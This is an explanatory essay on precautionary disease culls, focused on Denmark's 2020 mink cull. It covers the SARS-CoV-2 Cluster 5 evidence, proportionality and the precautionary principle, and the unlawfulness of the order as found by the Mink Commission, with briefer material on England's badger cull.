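# Precautionary mass culls of animals that are not to blame, from Danish mink to English badgers

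## What is a precautionary mass cull?

On 4 November 2020 the Danish government announced that it would cull every farmed mink in the country, about 17 million animals. A mutated form of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had passed from mink to people in North Jutland, and the head of Denmark's infectious disease institute warned that the mutations could make vaccines less effective.

A cull is the organised killing of animals to reduce or remove a population. People cull for many reasons, including overgrazing, but this section is about culls meant to control disease. A precautionary cull includes animals not known to be infected, because of what they might carry or spread. The Danish order was precautionary because it covered farms where nobody had found the virus. The English badger cull, which began in its recent form in 2013 to limit tuberculosis in cattle, was also precautionary.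 *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling* (Miguel, Grosbois and colleagues, 2020) traces the culling of livestock back to the European outbreaks of rinderpest, a cattle plague, in 1709.

Technical terms for these culls are inconsistent. Vets who write about foot-and-mouth disease use "pre-emptive culling" for any killing of animals at raised risk. The *Avian influenza overview October 2016–August 2017* uses "preventive" for culling on farms close to an outbreak or with a known link to one, and "pre-emptive" for clearing a whole area, even where no link is evident. A precautionary cull, as defined above, covers all of these.

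### Infected, exposed and uninvolved animals

A cull can kill three groups of animals. Infected animals carry the pathogen (the virus or bacterium that causes the disease), whether or not they look ill. Exposed animals could have caught it through some contact, such as a shared shed or feed lorry. Uninvolved animals have had no known contact of this kind, but are killed because they belong to the same population.

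The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets international rules for trade in animals. In the 2018 edition of its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, the definition of "stamping-out", the classic response to an outbreak, covers affected and suspected animals in the herd and, where appropriate, animals in other herds that have had direct or indirect contact with the infection. It does not cover herds that have had no contact.

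Officials decide which animals count as exposed, often by their distance from an infected farm. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (2014), a paper on foot-and-mouth control, sets out four options, each wider than the last: kill the animals on infected farms only; add farms with a known contact; add every farm that borders an infected one; or, instead of the bordering farms, add everything within 3 km. In 2016, Dutch authorities cleared commercial poultry within 1 km of a bird flu outbreak. Denmark used a radius of 7.8 km around infected mink farms. That covers nearly seven times the area of a 3 km circle and about sixty times that of a 1 km circle, so the choice of radius largely determines how many healthy animals count as exposed.

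In Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the authorities culled the animals on 2,026 infected farms and pre-emptively on another 8,570, according to *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009). Infected farms made up under a fifth of all those culled to control the disease. The official reason for even the widest culls was always hidden infection, in herds that had caught the virus but showed no signs yet, or whose signs the vets had missed. Killing healthy animals was never an explicit aim. In most precautionary culls, the government likewise justifies the killing by treating the animals as possibly infected, because it cannot tell which ones are.

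### Why blame does not apply

None of these animals is to blame, even the infected ones. Blaming someone assumes that they could have understood what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. A mink cannot know that it carries a virus or that the virus endangers the person who feeds it, and it cannot keep its distance from inside a wire cage. According to *Surveillance and control of SARS‐CoV‐2 in mustelids* (2021), a paper on the weasel family, farm staff brought the virus into the sheds and kept bringing it back.

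A cull is meant to prevent future infections, so it is not a punishment, which requires a finding that the individual committed some past act. The two can look alike from the animal's side, but an animal's innocence does not count against culling it, because the cull was never based on guilt. It therefore makes little sense to object that the mink did not deserve to die, since nobody claimed that they did. Critics have to argue that the killing was useless or avoidable, or that its benefits did not justify the harm.

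A precautionary cull also differs from killing one dangerous animal because the evidence for it concerns a whole population. When a court orders the death of a dog that has mauled two people, the evidence is about that dog, and killing it ends the danger. Suppose instead that one farm in a hundred harbours a disease and no test can identify that farm in time. Killing the animals on all hundred farms removes the danger, but the animals on the other ninety-nine die only because nobody could tell which farm had the disease.

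A second reason for killing healthy animals is that an epidemic needs them to spread. An outbreak's reproduction number is the average number of new infections that each infected animal causes, and once it falls below 1, the outbreak dies out. Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 3 and the number of contacts rises in proportion to crowding. Removing two thirds of the animals cuts the contacts by two thirds and lowers the reproduction number to 1, and any further removal ends the outbreak. In general, the cull must remove more than 1 − 1/R of the population, where R is the starting reproduction number. Tildesley and colleagues note that the same effect occurs between farms. Clearing an uninfected farm can slow an epidemic because it leaves fewer susceptible farms nearby.

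The arithmetic holds only if contacts rise with crowding. For some diseases, such as sexually transmitted ones, an animal has roughly the same number of relevant contacts however many others live around it, so its risk depends on the share of them that are infected. Indiscriminate killing leaves that share unchanged. Miguel and colleagues conclude that such a cull should not lower the risk to each surviving animal, although fewer animals will fall ill because fewer are left. Most real diseases lie somewhere between these two patterns. The survivors may also change their behaviour or breed faster, and *Effects of culling vampire bats on the spatial spread and spillover* (2023) lists both among the reasons why culls of wild animals can fail or even backfire. Killing every animal avoids these problems because none are left to spread the disease. Denmark could attempt that with caged mink, but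 England could only thin out its badgers, so the outcome there depends heavily on how the survivors mix and move.

Killing only infected animals would be better in almost every way, where possible. In the models of *The evolution of parasite virulence under targeted culling and harvesting* (2023), removing infected animals lowers the reproduction number most, and removing susceptible or recovered ones has only a limited effect. But infected wild animals are hard to identify, because they must be caught, tested, and then either held until the result arrives or caught again. One American programme that tested deer for tuberculosis and killed the positive ones cost $38,000 per infected deer, as Miguel and colleagues report, and proved unworkable.

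### How the two diseases move

A reservoir is a population in which a pathogen persists and from which it can infect others. Farmed mink became a reservoir for SARS-CoV-2 within months of the start of the pandemic. The virus enters a cell by attaching the spike protein on its surface to a protein on the cell called ACE2, and mink ACE2 is similar enough to the human version for the virus to use both. Once a worker had infected a few animals, crowding let the virus spread through the sheds, where it could circulate for weeks before anyone noticed.

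Viruses make copying errors, or mutations, as they multiply. Most don't benefit the virus, but occasionally one helps it infect its host, and descendants with that mutation crowd out the others. In a shed full of mink, the virus copies itself many times in a host that is new to it. *Natural and Experimental SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Domestic and Wild Animals* (2021) reports more mutations in virus samples from mink than is typical in samples from people, which suggests that the virus was adapting to mink. Several of the mutations were in the spike. One of them, Y453F, found on both Dutch and Danish farms, changes a single amino acid in the part of the spike that binds to ACE2.

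The virus could still infect human cells after adapting to mink, so it could pass back to people. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission between Mink (Neovison vison) and Humans, Denmark* (2021) describes this happening on three farms in North Jutland, where genetic sequencing found new variants in the mink and then in people living nearby. The *Preliminary report of an outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in mink and mink farmers* (2021) links at least 90 human cases to the first outbreak, in June 2020, including residents and staff of a nursing home and passengers on a bus trip. The returning virus was more worrying than the one that had infected the mink because its spike had changed. Vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike, and according to the 2024 review *SARS-CoV-2 Outbreaks on Mink Farms*, mutations there could affect how well that immunity works, how easily the virus spreads and how ill it makes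 people. Such mutations do not necessarily make the virus more dangerous.

*Mycobacterium bovis*, the bacterium that causes bovine tuberculosis, grows so slowly that laboratories may need six weeks to culture a sample. It can infect people, but pasteurising milk has removed most of that risk. The English badger cull was meant to protect cattle and the farmers who keep them. Both cattle and badgers can shed the bacterium in their breath and waste, so it can pass between them at close quarters or through shared pasture, feed and water.

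Nobody sees cattle and badgers infect each other, so researchers use the bacterium's genomes to estimate which species infects the other more often. Two samples whose DNA differs in only a few letters probably share a recent source. From a family tree of many samples, each labelled cow or badger, researchers can estimate how often the infection jumped in each direction. *Inferring Mycobacterium bovis transmission between cattle and badgers* (van Tonder, Thornton and colleagues, 2021) used 1,442 genomes from a large English culling experiment of 1998 to 2005 and estimated that badgers infected cattle at about twice the rate that cattle infected badgers. Spread within each species was much more common than either. Earlier estimates varied widely. One had badgers infecting cattle up to ten times as often as the reverse, and another, from Cumbria, had cattle infecting badgers at least ten times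 as often as the reverse. The 2021 study deserves more trust because it sampled the two species in far more even numbers, but its samples came from areas picked for their high rates of disease. The balance may well vary from place to place. It may also depend on what farmers do. The 2018 review *Bovine Tuberculosis in Britain and Ireland* points out that routine testing keeps removing infected cattle before they can infect badgers, while nothing comparable removes infected badgers.

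The local clusters of disease seem to have started when people moved infected cattle over long distances, not from a long-standing source of infection in wildlife, so badgers, like mink, probably caught the disease because of human activity. In the first year of area-wide culling in the experiment, van Tonder and colleagues report, an average of 11.3 per cent of the badgers had tuberculosis, ranging from 1.6 to 37.2 per cent between areas. On that average, close to nine in ten of the animals killed were uninfected, either exposed or uninvolved.

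### The proportionality test

European courts and governments use the proportionality test as a standard way to judge whether a harmful measure goes too far. The test has four steps, and a measure must pass all of them.

Suppose that one goat in a herd of forty tests positive for a contagious disease, and the district vet orders the whole herd killed.

- **Legitimate aim.** The order must serve a purpose that the vet is entitled to pursue. Protecting the neighbours' goats qualifies. Doing a favour to a rival cheesemaker does not.
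- **Suitability.** Killing the herd must be able to advance that aim. If wild deer already carry the disease to every farm in the valley, killing forty goats may achieve nothing.
- **Necessity.** No gentler measure may do the job equally well. If a reliable blood test takes three days and the farmer can keep the goats indoors for that long, the vet should test them and kill only the infected.
- **Balance.** The benefit must be worth the harm. Forty dead goats and a ruined farmer are too much to pay to spare the valley a week of mild coughing. They may not be too much if the disease would otherwise kill four thousand.

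Most real disputes are about necessity and balance, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the blood test misses one infected goat in ten. Testing then protects the neighbours slightly less well than killing the herd does, so strictly speaking the order passes the necessity step. At the balance step, the vet must still show that the small gain in safety over testing is worth the lives of all the goats that would have tested negative. A government that says "nothing else would have been as safe" has addressed only necessity.

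### The precautionary principle

The goat example assumes that the vet knows how the disease spreads and how good the test is. Often nobody knows, and the precautionary principle was written for that situation. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, a country that faces a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not delay cost-effective precautions just because the science is still uncertain. The European Union's treaties also list the principle under the environment, but EU institutions apply it to human, animal and plant health as well.

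The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the main guide to the principle's use in Europe. The principle can be invoked only if someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, could not determine the size of the risk with enough certainty. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, the principle can never justify arbitrary decisions.

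The measure must then meet six conditions. It should be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, non-discriminatory, and consistent with their past measures in similar cases. It should be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. It should be open to review as new data come in, and it should allow the authorities to decide who must produce the missing evidence. On proportionality, the Commission says that measures must not aim at zero risk, which hardly ever exists. Officials should also consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, although a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.

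People quote this text on both sides of most arguments. Ministers who want to act can cite its statements that missing proof of cause and effect is no excuse for doing nothing, that a credible minority view among scientists deserves a hearing, and that health outweighs money. Those who would rather wait can cite its statements that doing nothing can be a proper response and that the level of acceptable risk is a political choice. Philosophers have criticised the principle as vague because it permits action under uncertainty without specifying which action.

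The requirement to review precautionary measures is hard to apply to a cull. The Commission expects such measures to last only as long as the science is incomplete and the risk seems too high, and world trade rules likewise treat precautionary health measures as provisional. This works for a ban on a food additive, which a government can lift when better data arrive. A cull cannot be undone for the animals already killed, so a review can only change what happens on the next farm or in the next season. England's badger cull went season by season, which left room to reconsider, but Denmark's order to kill all its mink at once left very little.

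## What was known about the mink virus when Denmark ordered the cull?

Denmark's order of 4 November 2020 relied on a risk assessment that Statens Serum Institut (SSI), the state institute for infectious diseases, had delivered the day before. SSI said that Cluster 5, a mink variant with several changes in its spike protein, might make the vaccines then in development less effective. It also said that a large mink population would keep passing the virus to people and producing new variants. The evidence for this second claim was fairly good and had been building since June. The vaccine claim was based on a single unrepeated experiment on nine blood samples, yet the prime minister and SSI's director both stressed the danger to vaccines when they announced the order.

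### From one farm to 191

In mid-June 2020 Danish officials found the virus on a mink farm in Hjørring, in northern Jutland. A breeder connected with the farm was also infected, and was related to an infected employee of a nursing home that had an outbreak. Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet's *Redegørelse for regeringens beslutningsgrundlag* (2020), the health ministry's account of the advice it received, records that SSI was asked on 18 June whether human health was a reason to kill the animals. SSI replied that a reservoir in mink was very worrying and that killing them was relevant.

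Officials killed the mink on the first three infected farms as a precaution. They also sampled 125 herds, about a tenth of the country's total, and Statens Serum Institut found no virus in any of them. For six weeks no new farm tested positive.

Surveillance relied on throat swabs from up to five dead mink per farm every three weeks. On 12 August this testing found the virus again, in a herd about 20 km from the first farm. All five swabs were positive, although the herd had tested negative in the previous round. The virus was the same type as in June.

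This time the authorities did not kill the herds. They isolated infected farms and planned to retest them after at least six weeks, hoping to declare them clear. By 22 September the virus had been found on 20 farms, and nobody could fully explain how it was moving between them. Farmers on the most recently infected farms said they had been careful to avoid social contact. More than half of the people connected with the farms either never took a test or took tests so rarely that the tests would probably have missed an infection.

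On 1 October, with 41 herds infected, the government announced that it would cull the mink on infected farms and on every farm within 7.8 km of one. The number of infected farms still rose to 191 by 2 November. Two of the newest outbreaks, in Vejle and Esbjerg in southern Jutland, involved unrelated strains that people had probably brought in.

The isolation policy looks like a mistake in hindsight, because culling the mink on a handful of farms in August might have stopped the outbreak early. But an August cull might also have failed. The June culls took place when almost nobody in North Jutland was infected outside the mink outbreak, so few workers could carry the virus back into the sheds.

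The spread to people was easier to document. SSI sequenced a sample of the region's positive tests and looked for the genetic signature of the mink viruses. Mink viruses made up 12 per cent of sequenced cases in August, 18 per cent in September and 53 per cent in the first half of October. The October figure came from only 119 samples, so the true share could have been between 44 and 62 per cent. The timing in individual towns was also consistent with spread from mink. Jammerbugt, for example, had almost no human cases of the mink type until officials identified the first infected farm there on 30 September, after which the mink type quickly became dominant. SSI concluded that mink had caused about half of North Jutland's recent infections, directly or indirectly. Mink worsened an existing epidemic, since other strains drove most of the region's rise in cases during August and September,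 according to SSI's figures.

### What SSI claimed on 3 November

The Ministry of Environment and Food had asked SSI to assess only the risk to human health if mink farming continued as normal into 2021, without proposing solutions. SSI therefore assessed that scenario and did not compare a total cull with a smaller one or with better protection for farm workers. The necessity step of a proportionality test requires that comparison.

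SSI argued that the mink kept for breeding could become a reservoir for the virus. Danish farmers kill most of their mink for fur each winter and keep about 20 per cent for breeding, which would have left some 3.4 million animals out of 17 million. Some of those would never have been exposed to the virus, some would have antibodies, and some would have undetected infections, all in unknown proportions. Kits born in spring would have some protection from their mothers' antibodies, but this would fade within months. By summer Denmark would again have millions of susceptible mink, while the virus was still circulating and most people were probably unvaccinated. The events of 2020 could then recur, with more human illness and more chances for the virus to mutate.

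Each step was reasonable, but SSI did not estimate how likely a dangerous new variant was. It called the risk to public health considerable, and its conclusion mentioned vaccines only as part of that risk.

About four in five of the 17 million mink would have been killed for their fur that season even without the cull. The additional deaths were those of the breeding animals, and without them the industry had no obvious way to restart.

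To support the vaccine claim, SSI cited seven spike mutations it had found in mink and in people linked to the farms. Cluster 5 combined four changes in one virus. SSI had already warned on 21 September that changes in the spike could theoretically make vaccines less effective, and the laboratory experiment seemed to provide some evidence for this.

The two claims justified different measures. Cluster 5 had turned up on five farms in the far north, all of which the October order already covered. Killing healthy mink in southern Jutland could have helped against Cluster 5 only if the variant had spread there unnoticed. Only the reservoir claim justified killing every mink in the country, and much of that claim concerned the following summer.

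### The neutralisation experiment

People who have recovered from an infection have antibodies in their blood, some of which can stop the virus from entering cells. A neutralisation experiment measures how well they do this. Fomsgaard and Lassauniere (2020) described SSI's experiment in *Assessing cross-neutralization activity for SARS-CoV-2 spike mutants*, a page-and-a-half report dated 2 November.

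1. They took Cluster 5 virus from a human patient and grew it in monkey kidney cells. They then sequenced it to check that it had not picked up new mutations in the laboratory.
2. They took blood serum from ten people who had caught COVID-19 early in the Danish epidemic, before the mink outbreaks. One sample gave an unclear result, which left nine.
3. They diluted each serum in steps and mixed every dilution with a fixed amount of Cluster 5. They did the same with an ordinary strain that lacked the spike mutations, and ran each test twice.
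4. After an hour, they added the mixtures to fresh cells and waited 24 hours.
5. They measured how much viral protein the cells contained. The less protein there was, the better the antibodies had worked.

Each serum's result is its titre, the dilution at which it still blocks half of the virus. A serum with a titre of 68 can be diluted about 68-fold and still do that, so a higher titre means stronger antibodies.

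| Serum | Titre against ordinary virus | Titre against Cluster 5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 28 | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 68 | 5 | 13.6-fold |
| 3 | 54 | 9 | 6.0-fold |
| 4 | 67 | 30 | 2.2-fold |
| 5 | 186 | 67 | 2.8-fold |
| 6 | over 1,280 | over 1,280 | none measured |
| 7 | 846 | 606 | 1.4-fold |
| 8 | 186 | 54 | 3.4-fold |
| 9 | 291 | 177 | 1.6-fold |

Eight of the nine sera worked less well against Cluster 5. The loss varied widely and was largest in two sera with weak antibodies to begin with. The two strongest sera lost little or no effectiveness.

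Scientists soon gave different averages for these nine samples. Lassaunière, Fonager and colleagues, in *SARS-CoV-2 spike mutations arising in Danish mink and their spread to humans*, an SSI working paper published on 10 November, put the mean reduction at 3.58-fold, while the Danish Medicines Agency put it at 2.6-fold. The gap seems to come from the method of averaging. Serum 2 pulls the arithmetic mean up to about 3.6. The geometric mean, which suits data from repeated dilutions and gives less weight to extreme values, is 2.6.

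Fomsgaard and Lassauniere called their results preliminary and said that they were repeating the experiment. They had tested only nine people's blood against one sample of the virus, in one type of cell and one laboratory. Cluster 5 also grew more slowly than the ordinary strain, producing roughly a tenth as much virus after 24 hours, so it was hard to be sure that they had tested the same dose of each strain. Too much virus makes the antibodies look weaker than they are.

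Even a perfect laboratory result would have been weak evidence of how well a vaccine would work against the mink virus. The sera came from recovered patients, not vaccinated people. Antibodies are also only one part of immunity, and a person whose antibodies neutralise the virus less well can still have enough protection to avoid serious illness.

The following June, Lassaunière, Fonager and colleagues (2021) published a repeat of the experiment in *In vitro Characterization of Fitness and Convalescent Antibody Neutralization*. They retested eight of the nine samples, replacing every critical ingredient in case a faulty batch had caused the original result, and found the reduction again. In a larger set of 44 samples, the median titre fell from 62 to 39.5, or about 1.6-fold. Thirteen samples lost at least half of their strength, but only one passed the fourfold reduction that some researchers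 use as the threshold for resistance, compared with two of the nine samples in the working paper.

So SSI had found a real effect, but the first nine samples exaggerated it. The same study cites independent work in which blood from people given the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine showed a 3.4-fold reduction against a harmless test virus carrying the Cluster 5 spike changes. That reduction is larger than in the recovered patients but still less than fourfold.

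### How many people caught it

By 3 November 2020, SSI had counted 12 human cases of Cluster 5, a figure often confused with three others that circulated that month and afterwards. The patients were between 7 and 79 years old, and none had more than mild symptoms. SSI had traced four of them directly to infected farms. One patient lived on Zealand, on the other side of the country, and SSI did not know whether that person had any link to North Jutland.

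On 4 November, SSI reported 214 human infections with any of the mink viruses, including Cluster 5, among the 6,844 cases sequenced since the pandemic began. North Jutland had 200 of the 214. By 20 November, wider sequencing had raised the total to about 750. The largest figure, 4,000, is an estimate of everyone in Denmark who caught a mink-associated virus, whether or not a laboratory sequenced their sample. Lassaunière and colleagues repeat this estimate, and SSI later used the same number for Jutland.

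On 4 November, officials asked SSI whether it was right that only 12 people had caught Cluster 5, and its answer began with "Nej!" (no). Danish laboratories had sequenced only about one in seven positive tests, and SSI thought it likely that over 80 per cent of people with Cluster 5 had never had their sample sequenced. At that sequencing rate, the 12 known cases suggest about 80 infections among people who tested positive, plus others among people who never took a test.

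But there were also signs in SSI's own data that Cluster 5 was disappearing. The most recent case dated from 15 September, seven weeks before the order. Between mid-August and the end of September, SSI sequenced 53 mink-type infections from North Jutland, and 11 of them were Cluster 5. None of the 63 it sequenced in October were. Results took up to three weeks, so the data stopped in mid-October, and SSI could have missed a few chains of infection. Still, the figures available on 3 November gave reason to doubt that Cluster 5 was an urgent threat. After mass testing in North Jutland found no further cases, SSI announced on 19 November that the variant was very probably extinct.

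### The critics and SSI's reply

The earliest known objection came on 3 November, when Søren Brostrøm, director general of the Danish Health Authority, warned SSI and the top civil servant at the health ministry not to base a new risk assessment on worries about Cluster 5. The public learned of his warning only a year later, when an official inquiry into the cull heard evidence.

Others objected once the order was public. On 6 November researchers at the University of Copenhagen sent SSI a memo doubting that the institute's data pointed to a serious threat to vaccines. The Danish Medicines Agency, which assesses vaccines, was asked for its opinion only after the government had decided. It replied on 9 November with *Implications of mutations in the spike protein of Danish mink-derived SARS-CoV-2 isolates* (2020). The agency wrote that a 2.6-fold difference in an experiment of this type would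 normally have "at best, low biological significance", and that confirming it would take many more repeats and controls. It did not expect the mutations to have much effect on the first vaccines.

The World Health Organization (WHO) was more guarded at first. On 6 November it described the variant as moderately less sensitive to antibodies and asked for further studies. Four days later Margaret Harris, a WHO epidemiologist, called the global risk very low. *Detection of new SARS-CoV-2 variants related to mink* (2020), published on 12 November by the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), reported that Cluster 5 was the only mink variant to have raised specific concern and that nobody yet knew whether it affected reinfection or vaccines. It also warned that continued spread on mink farms could eventually produce other worrying variants.

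Kåre Mølbak, SSI's director, conceded on 9 November that the Cluster 5 variant was not worrying in itself and that people had given it too much weight. He said he would not be surprised if it had already died out, and that SSI's main concern since June had been the large reservoir of virus in mink. His colleague Tyra Grove Krause added that the experiment was one data point among many in the risk assessment.

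The written record mostly supports them. SSI called a mink reservoir very worrying on 18 June, months before Cluster 5 existed, and the November assessment's conclusion is about mink farming in general. Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet quotes SSI saying much the same in its account of 18 November.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of how SSI presented the danger. Mølbak had warned on 2 November that Denmark could, in the worst case, become "a new Wuhan", and he told the press conference two days later that the pandemic might start again from Denmark. Those warnings suit a vaccine-resistant virus that is already spreading better than a fear about what might evolve in the next generation of mink. Concern about the reservoir also doesn't easily explain why every mink had to be dead by 16 November, the deadline that officials gave to farmers outside the zones. SSI could answer that the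 number of infected farms had more than quadrupled in a month and that nobody knew how to stop the spread, but this is a much stronger reason to act fast around the outbreaks than in places with no infection.

Two Danish professors later made similar criticisms. The immunologist Jens Christian Jensenius wrote in 2021 that Cluster 5 did not justify a panicked cull, though experts widely accepted that large-scale mink farming could lead to new pandemics. In a 2022 book, Jens Lundgren, a professor of infectious diseases, called the risk assessment overdone but did not blame ministers for acting on it, since no government could easily ignore such a warning.

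### Less drastic courses

The most obvious alternative was to continue the zone cull, which covered infected farms (zone 1) and farms within 7.8 km of one (zone 2). Between 10 October and 30 November, about 11.4 million mink died in those two zones and another 4 million in zone 3, the rest of the country. Roughly a quarter of the deaths therefore resulted from the decision to extend the cull beyond zones 1 and 2.

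The steep rise in infected farms during October suggests that the zone cull was not working, or at least not quickly. But killing had begun only around 10 October, and farms that tested positive later that month may have been infected before then. SSI wrote on 3 November that if culling worked, the mink type should spread less among people in Central Jutland, where officials had identified the first suspected farm on 2 October, than it had in the north. SSI could not yet check this because the sequencing results ended in mid-October, about a week after the killing started.

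The papers for the ministers' meeting of 3 November offered a choice between a temporary halt to mink farming, which officials called hibernation, and a permanent ban. Appendices to the papers discussed legal problems with the culling under both options, so neither would have spared the animals. Farmers could have returned after a temporary halt, but the food ministry believed that killing all the breeding animals would end the industry.

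A milder halt was at least conceivable. Farmers outside the zones could have killed their fur animals as usual and kept the breeding stock alive without mating it in 2021. Without new kits, there would have been no summer population of millions of susceptible young mink, on which SSI's forecast depended. But well over half a million breeding animals, assuming they made up a fifth of zone 3's 4 million mink, would have spent the winter in sheds that infected workers could enter. Testing workers regularly would have reduced the risk, but little testing was taking place that autumn.

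Other countries responded differently. Lassaunière and colleagues list ten countries that found the virus on mink farms: Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Italy, France, Greece, Lithuania, Canada and the United States. The Dutch outbreaks began first, in April 2020. The Netherlands killed the mink on infected farms instead of clearing whole districts, but this did not prevent repeated outbreaks. According to Sentient Media, an outlet that campaigns on animal farming, at least 68 Dutch farms had tested positive by late 2020, compared with 220 in Denmark. The Dutch government then brought forward its planned 2024 ban on mink farming by about three years. In the United States, reporting an outbreak was voluntary, and four people in Michigan caught a mink strain in late 2020.

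*Monitoring of SARS-CoV-2 infection in mustelids*, a European report from 2021, found no direct link between the outbreaks on Dutch and Danish farms. The strains belonged to separate branches of the virus's family tree, and in both countries people had infected mink several times before the virus spread from farm to farm. That supports SSI's reservoir claim, because it shows that the Danish outbreak was not a one-off. The Dutch government, however, ended its mink industry by law without ordering every farmer to kill every animal within two weeks. The Danish industry was much larger, producing about 40 per cent of the world's mink pelts, so Dutch methods might not have been enough in Denmark.

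### What later research found

Research since 2020 has mostly confirmed that mink are an unusually good host for the virus. Between June and November 2020, 290 of Denmark's 1,147 mink farms, about a quarter, tested positive. Lassaunière and colleagues estimate that 3 to 4 million mink were infected, compared with fewer than 300,000 people in Denmark. They also report that another mink variant, with six spike changes, appeared after Cluster 5, so the virus was still changing, as SSI had predicted. *SARS-CoV-2 in animals*, a European review from 2023, found that most known cases of animals infecting people involved mink.

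The link between mink and dangerous variants is less clear. *Mutation Y453F in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2 enhances interaction* found that this mutation helps the virus attach to mink cells, but it has also turned up in people in South Africa, Russia and Switzerland with no known connection to mink. Another of the Cluster 5 changes, the loss of two amino acids at positions 69 and 70 of the spike, arose separately in several human strains, so half of the changes that made Cluster 5 look alarming could evidently arise without mink farms.

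Statens Serum Institut (SSI) argued in slides of September 2021 that the chance of a new variant depends directly on how much the virus multiplies in its hosts. On that reasoning, Danish mink added a great deal to the risk of new variants in Denmark but rather little to the risk worldwide. They had 3 to 4 million infections, compared with more than 140 million confirmed human cases worldwide by April 2021 and many more unconfirmed ones. The variants that partly escaped immunity in late 2020 and early 2021, such as those first described in South Africa and Brazil, appeared in people. The comparison is not quite fair to SSI, because a virus in a new species faces different selective pressures and may acquire mutations that would rarely arise in humans. Nobody has worked out how much weight to give that difference.

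Statens Serum Institut (SSI) became less worried about the danger over time. Its *Sundhedsfaglig vurdering af risiko for den humane sundhed*, which advised on whether farming could resume after 2021, described a health risk "of unknown size". SSI still feared that mink could infect farm workers and unvaccinated people, and that new variants could weaken existing vaccines. In a later report, covered by the regional outlet Nordsøposten, it judged that a return of mink farming would in practice carry only a limited risk to public health. SSI did not say that 17 million mink would have been safe, and any revived industry would have been tiny because 99 per cent of the farmers had by then decided not to carry on.

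It is impossible to establish with any precision whether the cull prevented serious harm. It almost certainly prevented some infections, because the mink viruses accounted for half of North Jutland's sequenced cases in early October and farms without mink were unlikely to keep spreading them. Most of that benefit probably came from clearing zones 1 and 2. That November, the government also closed restaurants, restricted travel and tested people on a huge scale in seven North Jutland municipalities, so it is hard to separate the cull's effect from the effects of these measures.

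The case for killing the zone 3 mink depends on outbreaks and variants that might have appeared in 2021 if the mink had lived. As far as anyone knows, no variant that spread worldwide came from the countries that kept their mink farms. That makes SSI's worst case look less likely than it sounded at the press conference, but those countries had far fewer mink than Denmark. Cluster 5 does not support the total cull, since the last known case came seven weeks before the government ordered it.

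## Why was the Danish order unlawful, and what followed?

The order to kill every mink in Denmark was unlawful because the government had statutory power to impose it in zones 1 and 2 but not in zone 3, away from the infected farms. Officials in the Ministry of Environment and Food knew about this gap in the law before the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced the cull on television on 4 November 2020. Parliament did not close it until 21 December, when the last recorded farm in zone 3 had already been empty for more than two weeks.

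An order can be a proportionate response to a danger and still be unlawful, if the people who gave it had no authority to do so. But in the Danish case lawfulness and proportionality are connected, because going to parliament first would have exposed the evidence to outside criticism while the animals were still alive.

The fullest account of the affair is Minkkommissionen's *Granskningskommissionen om sagen om aflivning af mink* (2022), the report of a commission of inquiry that parliament appointed in April 2021. The Mink Commission, as it is usually called in English, consisted of a judge, a law professor and a lawyer, and heard 74 witnesses.

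### What the law allowed

Section 30 of Denmark's Act on the Keeping of Animals lets the authorities fight an animal disease once it is on the relevant list, and ministerial regulations set out how.

The food ministry listed SARS-CoV-2 in mink in June 2020, a week after the first farm tested positive. Under the first regulation, the Danish Veterinary and Food Administration (the food agency) could order a whole herd killed once tests had confirmed infection, but not on suspicion alone. The regulation that replaced it in July did not allow compulsory killing, because the government had switched to isolating infected farms. Compulsory killing returned in October with the zone cull.

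None of these rules covered healthy herds far from an outbreak. Killing those herds also raised a constitutional problem, because the Danish state can take private property only under a statute, for the public good and with full compensation. Officials working on compensation in early November thought that killing healthy animals might count as taking property.

Parts of the government had known about the gap in the law for weeks. On 30 September the finance minister asked officials to prepare several scenarios, including killing all the mink. According to Minkkommissionen, the food ministry had told some of those who later met on 3 November that the law did not allow this, for example in a paper for a committee meeting on 1 October. Most of the others at the 3 November meeting had never heard that it was unlawful.

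After the story broke, legal scholars argued in public about whether the power existed. Four of the lawyers who assisted witnesses at the hearings, including Frederiksen's, argued that it did. They relied on the preparatory works of section 30, the background documents that Danish lawyers use to interpret a statute. Andreas Ehlers, a law professor, replied that nobody could read such a power into them. The Commission reviewed the legislation back to 1988 and concluded that there was clearly no authority.

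The Commission's view is more convincing. The food ministry had reached the same conclusion before the scandal began, and the justice ministry examined that conclusion on 5 November and found no reason to overrule it. The government then asked parliament for a new law.

### The meeting of 3 November

On 15 June, when the first Danish farm tested positive, the health minister, Magnus Heunicke, texted his officials to ask whether they should kill every mink. But on the morning of 3 November, the food ministry was still working on an ordinary proposal about the industry's future for a different committee.

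SSI's new risk assessment changed the timetable. Barbara Bertelsen, the most senior official in the Prime Minister's Office, called the heads of several ministries to a meeting at 14.45. Tejs Binderup, a division head at the food ministry, noted that Bertelsen found the existing plans far too lenient and called them provincial. Frederiksen agreed to Bertelsen's proposal that the coordination committee, the government's inner circle of ministers, should meet that evening. At 15.13 Bertelsen's office ordered the papers by 19.30 and put the justice ministry in charge of assembling them, although mink were the food ministry's responsibility.

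Officials therefore had about four hours to write the papers for a decision that would cost billions of kroner. The main paper went out at 20.12 without two of its appendices. The food ministry's copy went to a general mailbox, so Binderup and the head of his ministry, Henrik Studsgaard, did not receive it. The food ministry had added a sentence warning that killing all the breeding animals would be "fatal" for the industry. Bertelsen found the word too emotional and asked the justice ministry to delete the sentence, which it did without consulting the food ministry.

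The complete set arrived at 21.24, six minutes before the meeting. The legal problem appeared only in the two late appendices, both still drafts, and not in the main paper. One appendix contained a general reservation about whether the necessary authority existed. According to the other, current law covered neither the proposed temporary halt nor the proposed permanent ban. Binderup received the final version at 21.39, after the meeting had started.

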